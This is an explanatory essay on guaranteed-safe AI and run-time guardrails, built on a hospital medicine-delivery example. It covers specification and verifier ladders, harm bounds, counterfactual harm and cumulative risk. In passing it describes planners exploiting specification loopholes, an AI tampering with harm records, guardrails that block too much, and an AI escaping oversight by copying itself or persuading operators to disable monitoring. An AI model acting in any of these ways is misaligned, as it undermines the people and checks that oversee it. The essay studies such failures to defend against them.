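Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would bring if people managed to produce it. The right-hand column applies their scale to deliveries.

| Level | Specification | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI has orders to cut costs, and nothing states what must not happen. |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition and preference. | Pharmacists look at some plans and say which seem safe. |
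| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A neural network answers the question "will this plan seriously harm a patient?" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The stock stays above zero until the truck arrives. |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components that link human concepts to physical states | A formula limits the chance of serious harm, and a network decides which patients count as seriously harmed. |
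| 5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | An AI writes clauses for stock, dosage and storage temperature, and pharmacists approve each one. |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts formalise every way a supply plan can injure a patient. |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | The rules also settle how to weigh patients against staff, cost and everything else. |

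By the wording of the 2024 definition, Level 0 isn't guaranteed-safe because there is nothing to check. Level 1 doesn't qualify either, because a panel's intuitions about some plans don't provide a number for the next plan. Levels 3 to 7 can qualify if the world model and the verifier are good enough.

It is unclear whether Level 2 meets the definition. The definition allows asymptotic guarantees, even for harms that nobody can define formally. The Predictor's estimate might come with such a guarantee because it is trained toward a definite target, the Bayesian posterior, whereas a chatbot's opinion of a plan has no such guarantee. The definition also allows a distribution over specifications, which accommodates uncertainty about what a sentence means.

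A question put to the Predictor is at Level 2, since a neural network determines what "seriously harm" means. The 2026 design also lets people join statements with "and" and "not", so they could ask whether a patient will miss a dose and then need intensive care. The network answers the combined question directly, so its answer may not agree with its answers about the parts. Reaching Level 4 would require separate software to do the logic, while a network still supplied the meaning of each part.

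### The plan as a formula

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications in a language such as probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which describes how likely events are over time. In PCTL, the 1% limit on running out before the delivery is:

P≤0.01 [ ¬arrived U stock = 0 ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P≤0.01 [ … ] | The probability of what is in the brackets is at most 1%. |
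| ¬ | Not |
| arrived | The truck has reached the hospital. |
| U | Until: the left side stays true up to the moment when the right side becomes true, and that moment does come. |
| stock = 0 | The hospital has no doses left. |

In words, there is at most a 1% chance that the stock reaches zero while the truck is still on its way. Verification software can check this by giving each state of the world model a value. It assigns 1 to every state with no stock and no truck, and 0 to every state in which the truck has arrived in time. Every other state gets the average value of the states that could follow it, weighted by their probabilities. The starting state's value is the probability that the stock runs out before the truck arrives, and the software compares it with 1%.

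The formula has one meaning, which anyone can inspect before the first truck leaves. It covers every way a cupboard can become empty in the world model, including combinations of busy days and delays that no one has thought about, but it covers no other harm. The table gives assumed figures for three plans.

| Plan | Chance of running out | Chance of serious harm to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Truck on day five, full doses | 0.2% | 0.1% |
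| Truck on day seven, full doses | 30% | 15% |
| Truck on day eight, half doses | 0.1% | 40% |

In the two plans with full doses, the risk to patients is half the risk of running out, so stock looks like a good proxy for safety. An AI optimizing to save fuel will choose the third plan, which easily satisfies the formula but is the most dangerous of the three. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a system that plans well is working against it.

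Engineers could add a clause that specifies the dose. The AI might then turn patients away, accept medicine that has spoiled in the heat, or take a truck from another hospital. Each clause closes one loophole but leaves open any the engineers haven't thought of.

They could instead write a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, it might allow only plans that keep every dosage, storage temperature and admission rule unchanged and leave at least 20 doses at every hospital. This closes many loopholes, but it rejects a plan that would save lives by lending 45 of a quiet hospital's 60 doses to a busy one.

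A Level 4 formula could use a neural network to recognise serious harm in patients' records. If the network recognises 80% of cases and misses the rest at random, a proven limit of 1% on recognised harm implies a limit of 1.25% on actual harm. But a plan could shift injuries towards the kinds that the network misses, and then actual harm could be far above 1.25% while recognised harm stayed within its 1% limit.

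### The plan as a question

The question "Will this plan seriously harm a patient?" covers half doses, spoiled medicine and the hospital that lost its truck, without anyone listing them in advance. It could even cover a danger that pharmacists discovered last month, if the Predictor's data include the discovery. But it doesn't specify how serious the harm must be, how soon it must happen, or whether going without medicine counts as harm.

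The 2026 design defines harm with a statement H that must be definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues say that people should choose H because the choice is normative. They give "Red is the best color" as an example of an invalid statement because it expresses a preference. "This plan is unacceptable" may have the same defect, and they offer no guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth. A safer H would describe an event, such as "a patient on this hospital's list dies or suffers permanent injury within 30 days because of the plan".

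Even that sentence has more than one reading. "Because of the plan" might cover only injuries from something done to a patient, such as a spoiled dose, or it might also cover injuries from something not done, such as a missed dose. Suppose the plan's risk is 0.1% under the narrow reading and 4% under the broad one. A Bayesian system divides its posterior between the readings. If the broad one has 30% of the weight, the estimated risk is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 4%, or 1.27%, so a 1% limit blocks the plan.

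In this way a plausible hazardous reading raises the estimate without anyone having to settle what the sentence means. But the plan still passes if the broad reading has a weight below about 23%. Correcting the weights takes evidence about how people use the words, not delivery records, because what happened to the patients is the same under both readings. A more cautious operator could use the highest risk under any plausible reading, which is 4%, much as the 2024 harm bound does with theories.

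### Semantic coverage and how to test it

This approach fails if the Predictor has ruled out the reading that people intended. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that a Predictor with enough data and computation will have *semantic coverage* for the statements that matter. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a family of questions if it never confidently excludes the intended reading, except where the data logically justify doing so. Any remaining ambiguity then appears as uncertainty in its answers.

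Their case starts from the language skills of existing models. They also apply their argument about simple explanations to meanings as well as facts, and expect a mistaken meaning to explain the data less compactly than the right one. This argument is convincing for "the hospital ran out", because stock counts and patients' complaints help define the phrase. It is weaker for "serious harm", because doctors, patients and courts use the phrase differently.

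The definition also sets no minimum weight for the intended reading. If a broad reading had 10% of the posterior, it wouldn't have been confidently excluded, but the estimated risk would be 0.49% and the plan would pass.

Bengio and colleagues would check for semantic coverage with the paraphrase, translation and contradiction tests described earlier, including in fields where the training data consist mostly of reports. They also propose testing whether probabilities are consistent with implications. For example, "a patient will die for lack of medicine" should never get a higher probability than "a patient will be seriously harmed", because the first statement implies the second.

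A Predictor that fails these tests is clearly unreliable, but passing them is weaker evidence of reliability. For example, a Predictor that always takes "harm" to mean injury by something done to the patient could give the same answer in every language. The implication test would reveal this mistake only if a tester thought to ask about patients who go without medicine.

### When harm and its record come apart

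Even a perfectly clear definition of harm needs data about when harm has occurred, and those data usually come from a record. Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare two theories that make the same predictions about everything except H, which equals 1 when harm has occurred in one theory and when someone has recorded harm in the other.

As long as the register is accurate, the theory that H refers to patients and the theory that H refers to the register assign the same probability to every observation. The ratio of their posteriors therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data arrives. Even ten years of accurate entries wouldn't make a system more confident that H refers to patients.

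The evidence distinguishes the two theories only when the record is false, and then it favours the wrong one. Suppose each theory starts with a probability of 50%, and a hospital runs out of medicine but its register reads "no shortage". The theory about actual shortages gave that entry a 1% chance, while the theory about records gave it 90% because it accounts for the manager hiding shortages. The first theory's posterior falls to about 1.1%, and a second false entry of the same kind would reduce it to about 0.01%. The system would therefore become increasingly certain that harm is whatever the register records.

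If a verifier judges harm by the register, a delivery AI has an incentive to tamper with that record, because it can lower its measured risk by keeping a clinic's reports from reaching the ministry.

The harm bound still gives some protection. If the threshold α is small enough, the set of plausible theories very probably contains both theories until the record first fails. The bound uses the highest risk under any theory in the set, so it accounts for actual harm. If tampering is also harmful under the theory about actual harm, the verifier can block the first plan that involves tampering. Bengio and colleagues claim only that a system could try to avoid the first instance of tampering this way.

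The guarantee no longer applies after the first failure, because the records no longer follow the theory about actual harm. That theory can then drop out of the set, and the highest remaining risk may be the risk of a recorded shortage. An accidental failure, such as a clerk forgetting an entry, has the same effect on the mathematics as a deliberate one, and every national health register already contains such mistakes.

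A richer theory could include the clerk's errors and so remain valid despite them. The 2026 design moves in this direction by treating a register entry as someone's claim, so the system has to infer whether a shortage occurred and no longer equates the record with the harm by construction. But it still has to learn what "a shortage occurred" means when every available record is false, with no observation of the true answer to learn from.

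### Formal definitions of harm

Some researchers have tried to define harm mathematically. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but the risky one kills some people who would have lived without it.

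No statistic about outcomes alone can separate the two treatments. Richens and colleagues therefore compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. The harm done by an action a that led to outcome y is

h(a, y) = the sum over y* of P(the default would have led to y*, given a and y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here U is the value of an outcome to the patient, and y* ranges over the outcomes that the default could have produced. Because of the "max", only cases in which the patient would have been better off under the default count as harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the average harm is the probability that a patient dies under the treatment but would have lived without it. This is 0 for the gentle treatment and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the risky one, which kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it.

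Richens and colleagues also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. The gentle treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while the risky one has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both therefore improve survival by 0.3, and a system that maximises expected utility ranks them equally. Its designers can make it rank the gentle treatment higher by subtracting a penalty proportional to the harm.

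This distinction matters for how people word H. The 2026 guardrail compares the chance of H if the system acts with its chance if the system withholds its output. If H is "the patient dies", both treatments reduce the chance from 50% to 20%, so they look equally safe. People would have to write the comparison into H, as in "the treatment kills a patient who would otherwise have lived". PCTL cannot express this, because its formulas describe only what happens under a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues do allow specifications that contain such counterfactual questions.

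To answer them, a system needs evidence about mechanisms, such as autopsies, as well as outcome data. If 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, the share who would die with treatment but live without it could be anything from 0% to 20%. A larger trial wouldn't narrow that range. Without evidence about mechanisms, a cautious verifier would have to assume 20%.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to the default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action and the default are identical, so the formula gives zero harm. They replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing that the person could normally expect. An action harms someone if it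 meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

For the second condition, Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that can handle backup causes. Suppose the AI cancels a truck carrying medicine to a hospital, and an hour later the only bridge collapses. The hospital would have run out even if the truck had set off, so a simple comparison of outcomes would not count the cancellation as harmful. Their definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the bridge never stopped this truck. Sending the truck would then have brought the medicine, so the cancellation caused the shortage. Richens and colleagues have a more general version of their own definition that can give the same result by tracing particular causal paths. Beckers and colleagues reply that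 it gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the paths.

The default utility separates harming someone from failing to help. Beckers and colleagues use the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The same choice of default arises whenever medicine is scarce. Moving 20 of a hospital's usual 60 doses to an outbreak elsewhere may harm the patients who go without if every hospital can expect its usual supply, but it may not if a hospital can expect only a fair share of the national stock.

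The judgment of harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The crash injures its passenger, Bob, but hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. They call this harm but not *strict harm*, since the alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and he would then have avoided both collisions. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option, the car has strictly harmed him.

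Beckers and colleagues leave such disputes open, but their definition makes it clear whether people disagree about the utilities, the default or the options, and an auditor can read all three in the specification. With a question in natural language, the same choices are spread through the Predictor's posterior, where no one approves them individually. But the formal definition requires someone to specify these choices for every kind of patient and plan. Dalrymple and colleagues call it an "appealing starting point" but expect it to be very hard to apply inside a complex world model. The 2024 harm bound works with either a formal or a natural-language definition, because it needs only a yes-or-no H.

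### Translating sentences into formulas

An AI could do much of the formal writing by translating what people say. Dalrymple and colleagues outline such a translator for mathematics, in which language models would turn informal statements into formal ones. The models would learn partly from human-checked examples and partly from *cycle consistency*, checking that a statement still matches the original after being translated into formal language and back. A second AI would try to prove the formal statements. If a statement is provable and helps to prove other results just as the informal version does, the translator would treat it as correct and learn from it.

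This feedback is less useful for safety specifications, because a mistranslated specification can be very easy to prove. Suppose the translator turns "the hospital must never run out" into "the stock never falls below zero". A hospital can't hold a negative number of doses, so every plan passes. The translation back into English might also look close enough to the original that nobody notices the error.

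Other errors are harder to classify as errors because the original sentence is ambiguous. "The chance of running out should be at most 1%" could refer to each day or to the whole month, and a formula for either would be a faithful translation. But if a hospital has a 1% chance of running out on each of 30 days, and the days are independent, its chance of running out at least once is about 26%.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI generate cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. Here the AI could show a pharmacist a plan with a 0.5% risk each day, which passes the daily limit but has a 14% risk over the month. The pharmacist can then choose between the specifications without reading formal logic.

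Bengio's proposal for Scientist AI is similar, except that it keeps the alternative meanings. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues described a system that would learn to interpret a sentence as a probability distribution over formal meanings, because labelling enough examples of harm by hand would be impractical. If the system could write out the meanings with substantial probability, people could reject the wrong ones, and a verifier could check a plan against all the others. That would bring a natural-language H close to Level 5. The 2026 design has no component that does this.

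### How good the definition of harm has to be

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that they haven't solved how to choose H. They write that an H able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". But they argue that H doesn't have to be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. A poor definition would lead to poor decisions about which outputs to block, but it wouldn't create an incentive for the Predictor to distort its answers, because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of those answers.

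Bengio and colleagues give severe and fairly concrete examples of H. In one, the system escapes human oversight, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. In another, a chatbot causes severe mental-health harm to a given number of users who were healthy at the start. They suppose that this would take 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use this calculation to illustrate scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

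How much protection the safety theorem gives depends on the choice of H. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare applies to harms that need many coordinated errors. It gives little protection if H is an ordinary shortage, such as a hospital running out of medicine, because a single wrong estimate can cause one.

The claim that H can be imperfect is also less reassuring once another AI proposes the plans, because a planner might search for gaps in the definition, while the Predictor doesn't. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful and still passes the check on H, such as a plan that gives patients half their medicine. A planner that picked at random would rarely choose it, but one that looks for the cheapest plan could find it quickly because it saves money on medicine.

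Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A planner that has reached the 1% limit then gains nothing by pursuing 0.1%. But it still gains by cutting costs, and it will use any freedom the specification leaves to do so.

Operators could make such gaps harder to exploit by requiring a plan to pass both the formula and the question. The half-dose plan passes the formula, but it can fail the question if the Predictor gives enough weight to the broad reading of harm. If the Predictor underestimates the chance of a late truck, the plan can still fail the formula, as long as the verifier's world model doesn't come from the same Predictor.

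## Using the harm estimate as a run-time verifier

Once people have defined harm, a guardrail has to apply the definition to one action at a time. Bengio describes ordinary safety tests as spot checks, which may miss the situation that matters. Nobody can test an AI system in every situation it might meet, but it may be feasible to judge a single action in a known situation. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI's first use will be as a guardrail that is meant to monitor other AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

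### One delivery plan goes through the check

Suppose the hospital has 60 doses and has just had its first busy day. A planning AI proposes sending the truck on day five. Under the 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the check would run as follows:

1. The guardrail receives the proposed action and its context, such as the current stock and recent demand.
2. Each plausible theory predicts which states of the world could follow. To get the theory's probability of harm, the guardrail multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that the state counts as harmful, and adds up the results. If harm means an empty cupboard, this is simply the chance of an empty cupboard, which is 0.2% under ordinary demand and 3% under an early outbreak.
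3. The guardrail takes the highest of these figures, 3%, as its upper bound.
4. It compares the bound with the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, it blocks the plan.

If the guardrail rejects a plan, the planner can propose another. If a plan to use a truck on day four has a 0.05% risk of harm under ordinary demand and a 0.6% risk under an outbreak, the bound is the higher figure, 0.6%. The guardrail releases the plan because that is within the allowed limit.

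Engineers already use a similar technique called *shielding*, in which software blocks actions that are too risky according to a known model of the environment. The 2024 bounds don't require knowing which model is right, as long as the right one is among the theories being considered.

Blocking actions can enforce only some rules. A guardrail can enforce "never send a truck without a working refrigerator" by stopping any truck that lacks one, but it can't enforce "the hospital eventually gets its medicine", because blocking trucks never delivers anything. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of guardrails for AI agents, lists further difficulties: the guardrail may misjudge whether an action breaks a rule, the effects may be irreversible, and untrusted text may influence what the agent proposes. The study therefore uses "certified" in only two senses: the guardrail either enforces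 a rule, assuming certain judgements are correct, or limits the risk under stated probabilistic assumptions. The 2024 harm bound is of the second kind.

### The ladder of verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they would produce. The right-hand column applies their scale to deliveries.

| Level | Verifier | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | The developer says that the planner is safe. |
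| 1 | Ad hoc tests | Engineers try a few situations that occur to them. |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | Every delivery planner faces the same 500 cases. |
| 3 | Tests built from a template with random details | Software varies the stock, the weather and the road closures. |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing, in which a tool adapts its tests to the system's responses | The tool finds that late trucks cause trouble and tries even later ones. |
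| 5 | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states | The tool looks for inputs that change how the planner's network represents an outbreak. |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | A simulator samples demand at random, and its estimate of the risk slowly approaches the right figure. |
| 7 | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing | The simulator starts with the cases most likely to fail. |
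| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for how much remains uncovered | After an hour, the simulator gives a risk of 0.4% and a maximum error of 0.3 percentage points. |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero | The verifier proves that the risk is at most 0.2%. |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check | A pharmacist can follow the whole argument. |

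"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says strong guarantees need Level 8, 9 or 10. The tests at Levels 1 to 5 can find failures, but they don't put an upper bound on how many remain.

An exact calculation of the 2024 strong bound would reach Level 9 if its assumptions held and the operator added δ, the probability that the bound fails, to the stated risk. The simpler bound for independent data would reach only Level 6, even with exact posteriors, because nobody can tell when enough data have arrived for it to apply.

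A neural network's estimate is at Level 6 at best, because Bengio and colleagues give no rate at which the Predictor approaches the posterior. Level 8 would require a proven bound on the error after a given amount of training.

A proof certificate is at Level 9, or Level 10 if people can read it. But the ladder ranks only the verifier, so a Level 9 proof that uses a poor model of demand could protect patients less than a Level 6 estimate that accounts for outbreaks.

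### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a game small enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly. The game is a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an arm and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms has ten features, written as a list of 0s and 1s that the agent can see. A hidden list of the same length determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. For example, if an arm's list starts 1101, the hidden list starts 1011, and the rest of both lists is 0s, the average reward is 2.

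If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. Each pull of an arm with an average reward of 2 therefore has about a 1.7% chance of causing an explosion, compared with about 13% for an average of 3 and 45% for an average of 4. The most profitable arms are the most dangerous, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety.

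At the start of each episode, the program picks the arms' features and the hidden list at random. The agent gives all 1,024 possible hidden lists the same prior probability and updates these probabilities after each reward. It chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. Its choices depend on what it has learned, so the data aren't independent. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold C, and the episode ends if no arms are left.

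Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at various values of C.

| Guardrail | Risk that it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true risk, calculated from the hidden list | Almost no explosions when C was small enough, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The average risk over all 1,024 lists | No explosions at small C; many at larger C, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
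| Rule for independent data | The risk under the list with the largest product of posterior and risk | About as cautious as the strong bound with a low α |
| Strong bound | The highest risk under any list that passes the α test | Almost everything blocked when α was close to 0, and very little when α was close to 1 |

With α close to 0, the strong bound blocked nearly every arm even at the larger values of C, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising α let the agent take more risks and earn more reward, but at C = 0.1 and high α, explosions ended episodes so early that the reward began to fall again. With α in the middle of its range, the strong bound performed much like the posterior average. It sometimes had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the opposite, so its extra caution gave no clear advantage.

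In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the strong bound was at least as high as the true risk. They ran another 10,000 episodes in which the agent picked arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no early endings. The theory guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − α/P(true list). Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guaranteed probability is about 90% when α is 0.0001, and there is no guarantee when α is above about 0.001. At the larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theory guaranteed.

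This success came mostly from the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the bound at large α was usually too low. A guardrail can therefore overestimate the risk of most actions but underestimate it for the dangerous ones. An operator testing a guardrail would need to measure its errors on dangerous actions separately. This is much harder outside a game because dangerous actions are rare and nobody knows their true risk.

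Because the posteriors are exact, the experiment cleanly tests how cautious the bounds are. When the strong bound blocked a safe arm, it did so because of the rule itself, not a badly trained network. But the game favours the posterior average, because the program draws the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the posterior average gives the right risk over many episodes. In a real system, nothing guarantees that the prior is right. Harm is also unambiguous in the game, the posteriors are exact, and the agent doesn't search for mistakes in the guardrail, so the experiment can't show how well the method copes with approximation errors or a clever planner.

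### How the 2026 guardrail decides

The 2026 design applies the check to the Predictor's own answers as well as to other systems' actions, because publishing a forecast can cause harm. Suppose a newspaper asks how likely the hospital is to run out of medicine. If the published figure is high, worried patients will collect their doses early and make a shortage more likely.

The software around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, first looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. If the chance of running out is 6% plus 0.4 times the published figure, the scaffold should choose 10%, because 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%. The Predictor then estimates the probability of the harm event H in two cases: if the scaffold releases the forecast, and if it returns "no prediction" instead. The guardrail calculates

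increase = logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld)

where logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A negative result counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the forecast if the increase is at least as large as a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call this threshold α, but it has nothing to do with the α that decides which theories are plausible. The table shows some verdicts for a threshold of 0.1.

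| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 1% | 1.05% | 0.05 | Release |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 50% | 52% | 0.08 | Release |
| 90% | 5% | 0 | Release |

For rare events, the rule measures the proportional increase in risk, so doubling a tiny risk counts about as much as doubling a risk of 1%. This makes sense for catastrophes, where even a very small probability matters. It is less suitable for common harms. The guardrail allows an increase from 50% to 52%, even though this adds 2,000 times as much probability of harm as an increase from 0.001% to 0.002%.

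The rule uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior average, so the 2024 guarantee doesn't apply. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the safety case also doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, such as underestimating the risk of a single delivery plan.

A separate threshold, A_safe, limits how much the guarded system may raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment, compared with a system that always withholds its answers. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the posterior, its guarded deployment would exceed A_safe. The paper's main theorem is about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor.

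### Why passing every query does not settle the total

For the exploding bandit, Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action had a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A guardrail that limits the risk of each action to 10% could approve all 25. Even an arm with a 1.7% risk has about a 35% chance of exploding within 25 pulls. To keep the total risk below 1%, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.04%.

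Errors in the world model accumulate in the same way. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for a fallible model, if the model has a 0.001 probability of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps gives only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, confidence that the system will stay safe. The remaining 63% is the probability that the proof may no longer apply, not the probability of harm, because a model can be wrong in harmless ways. Reaching 99% confidence over 1,000 steps would require an error probability of about 0.00001 per step.

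Another weakness of the 2026 guardrail is that its baseline can move. It compares releasing an answer with withholding it after earlier answers have had their effects. Suppose the probability of H starts at 0.1%, and each answer passes the guardrail but raises the log-odds by just under 0.1. If the increases add up, 50 answers raise the log-odds by almost 5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 150 and brings the probability of H to about 13%.

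Answers can also be harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose two depots each keep a spare truck in case a delivery truck breaks down. Advising either depot to lend out its spare is safe, because the other can cover for it. But if both depots follow that advice, no spare is left. The guardrail could catch this if the context for the second query included the first answer. In the 2026 design, the context can include a history of past queries but doesn't have to.

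Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that passing every query doesn't guarantee that the deployment stays within A_safe. Even with a perfect Predictor, someone has to check or assume this separately for each H and each way of deploying the system. They say in an appendix that, with enough computing power, the guarded system approaches the safety of one with a perfect Predictor. But if risk builds up even with a perfect Predictor, more computing power won't remove that risk.

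One proposal is to divide A_safe among the answers. If A_safe is 1 and the system will give 50 answers, each could have a threshold of 0.02. This works only if someone shows that limiting each answer's increase also limits the total. It also requires a limit on how long the system runs, because no fixed positive threshold is small enough for an unlimited number of answers.

A flexible budget would waste less of the allowed risk than a fixed limit on each action. Suppose a hospital accepts a total risk of 1% a month and needs 25 routine deliveries with a risk of 0.03% each. These use 0.75%, which leaves enough for an emergency delivery with a risk of 0.2% that a fixed limit of 0.04% per delivery would have blocked. The operator would have to decide when the budget resets, since 1% a month allows about 11% over a year. Bengio and colleagues leave resets, running totals and changing thresholds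 to future work.

Another approach is to calculate the risk of the whole sequence. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to limit the probability that an AI agent breaks a policy at any point in a run. Engineers first test each tool on examples with known answers and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. Logical rules then trace how a failure could lead to a violation, and an optimisation finds the highest probability of violation consistent with those limits.

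Suppose a tool that removes patients' names from records makes no mistakes in 1,000 tests. Its failure rate is then below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If an agent uses the tool 25 times and any failure would reveal a name, the probability of a violation is at most about 7.5%, even if the failures aren't independent. This method comes closer to Level 9 than a neural estimate does, but it needs tests that resemble the real task. Running thousands of realistic tests is easy for a tool that removes names but not for a Predictor's estimates of rare disasters.

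### Overcaution and the search for a cautious theory

The search for the riskiest plausible theory has to happen while the system is running. This is easy in the bandit game, because a computer can check 1,024 lists for each of ten arms. With 40 features instead of ten, there would be about a trillion lists.

Blocking an action can take much less computation than approving it. The guardrail can block the action as soon as the search finds one plausible theory under which the risk is above the limit, but to approve it, the guardrail has to rule out every such theory. An operator who needs quick answers would therefore have to block the action whenever the search is unfinished, which adds to the overcaution.

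The neural network that Bengio and colleagues propose for this search could sample theories at a low temperature to concentrate on the highest-scoring ones. In the earlier demand example, the products of posterior and risk were 0.006 for steady demand, 0.015 for seasonal demand and 0.09 for an epidemic. If the network samples in proportion to these products, it samples the epidemic theory 81% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the products before sampling, which raises the figure to 97%.

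This search finds the theory with the largest product, which isn't always the one that sets the strong bound. Suppose a fourth theory has a posterior of 0.5% and gives a 100% risk. Its product is 0.005, so the network would rarely pick it, and almost never at a low temperature. But if the theory passes the α test, the strong bound is 100%. To find that bound, the network would have to choose among the theories that pass the test by risk alone.

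A guardrail could make overcaution less of a problem by helping the planner find an acceptable plan. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, includes such a guardrail, a language model that receives the user's instruction, the current screen state and the proposed action. If it blocks the action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. In the delivery example, a planner told that the stock might run out before day five could move the truck to day four instead of giving up.

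However, unless the guardrail calculates the strong bound exactly, each new attempt gives it another chance to make a mistake. If a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of unsafe plans at random, a planner that submits 100 different unsafe plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The explanations might also help the planner find plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is still an open problem to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. Operators could limit the number of attempts and send the case to a person when the planner reaches the limit.

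The mentor that Bengio and colleagues suggest as a remedy for overcaution may not be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor and could cause irreparable damage with a single mistake. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains, and abstaining always gives a reward of zero. This is a reasonable model of an investor who can skip a trade, but not of a hospital that is about to run out of medicine, where doing nothing could harm patients.

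### When refusing to act is dangerous

A fixed limit on risk can make matters worse when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the hospital has a 90% chance of running out without a delivery, and the best available plan would reduce this to 5%. A guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the plan and leaves the hospital with the 90% risk. The 2026 rule instead compares the plan's risk with the risk of doing nothing, so it releases the plan.

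But the comparison can make a bad plan look acceptable. Suppose the risk is 30% without a delivery, 31% with plan A and 2% with plan B. If the planner proposes plan A, the log-odds rise by only about 0.05, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 accepts it. The guardrail evaluates plan B only if the planner proposes it. A better check would compare each proposal with the safest plan the operator already has.

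Bengio and colleagues note that their rule assumes withholding an answer is the conservative choice and leads to inaction. They say the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding carries its own risk. A system that takes actions also needs a conservative default action or policy to use when its proposal looks too risky.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe such a default for self-driving cars. While the car is moving, monitors check whether the assumptions in its world model still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system that guarantees a smaller set of essential safety rules and assumes less about the surroundings. There can be several layers of backup.

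For medicine deliveries, the backup could be a standing order that sends each hospital a fixed weekly supply, combined with a local reserve of 20 doses. This would be less efficient than a plan that responds to demand, but engineers could verify it in advance with a simple model. If the guardrail blocked a plan, it would use the standing order so that the hospital still received a delivery.

The backup has to work in the conditions that make the main plan fail. If both depend on the same bridge, a flood could stop both. The guardrail also needs to check whether each plan would leave the backup available. Lending a truck to another district might carry little immediate risk but leave no vehicle for next week's standing order.

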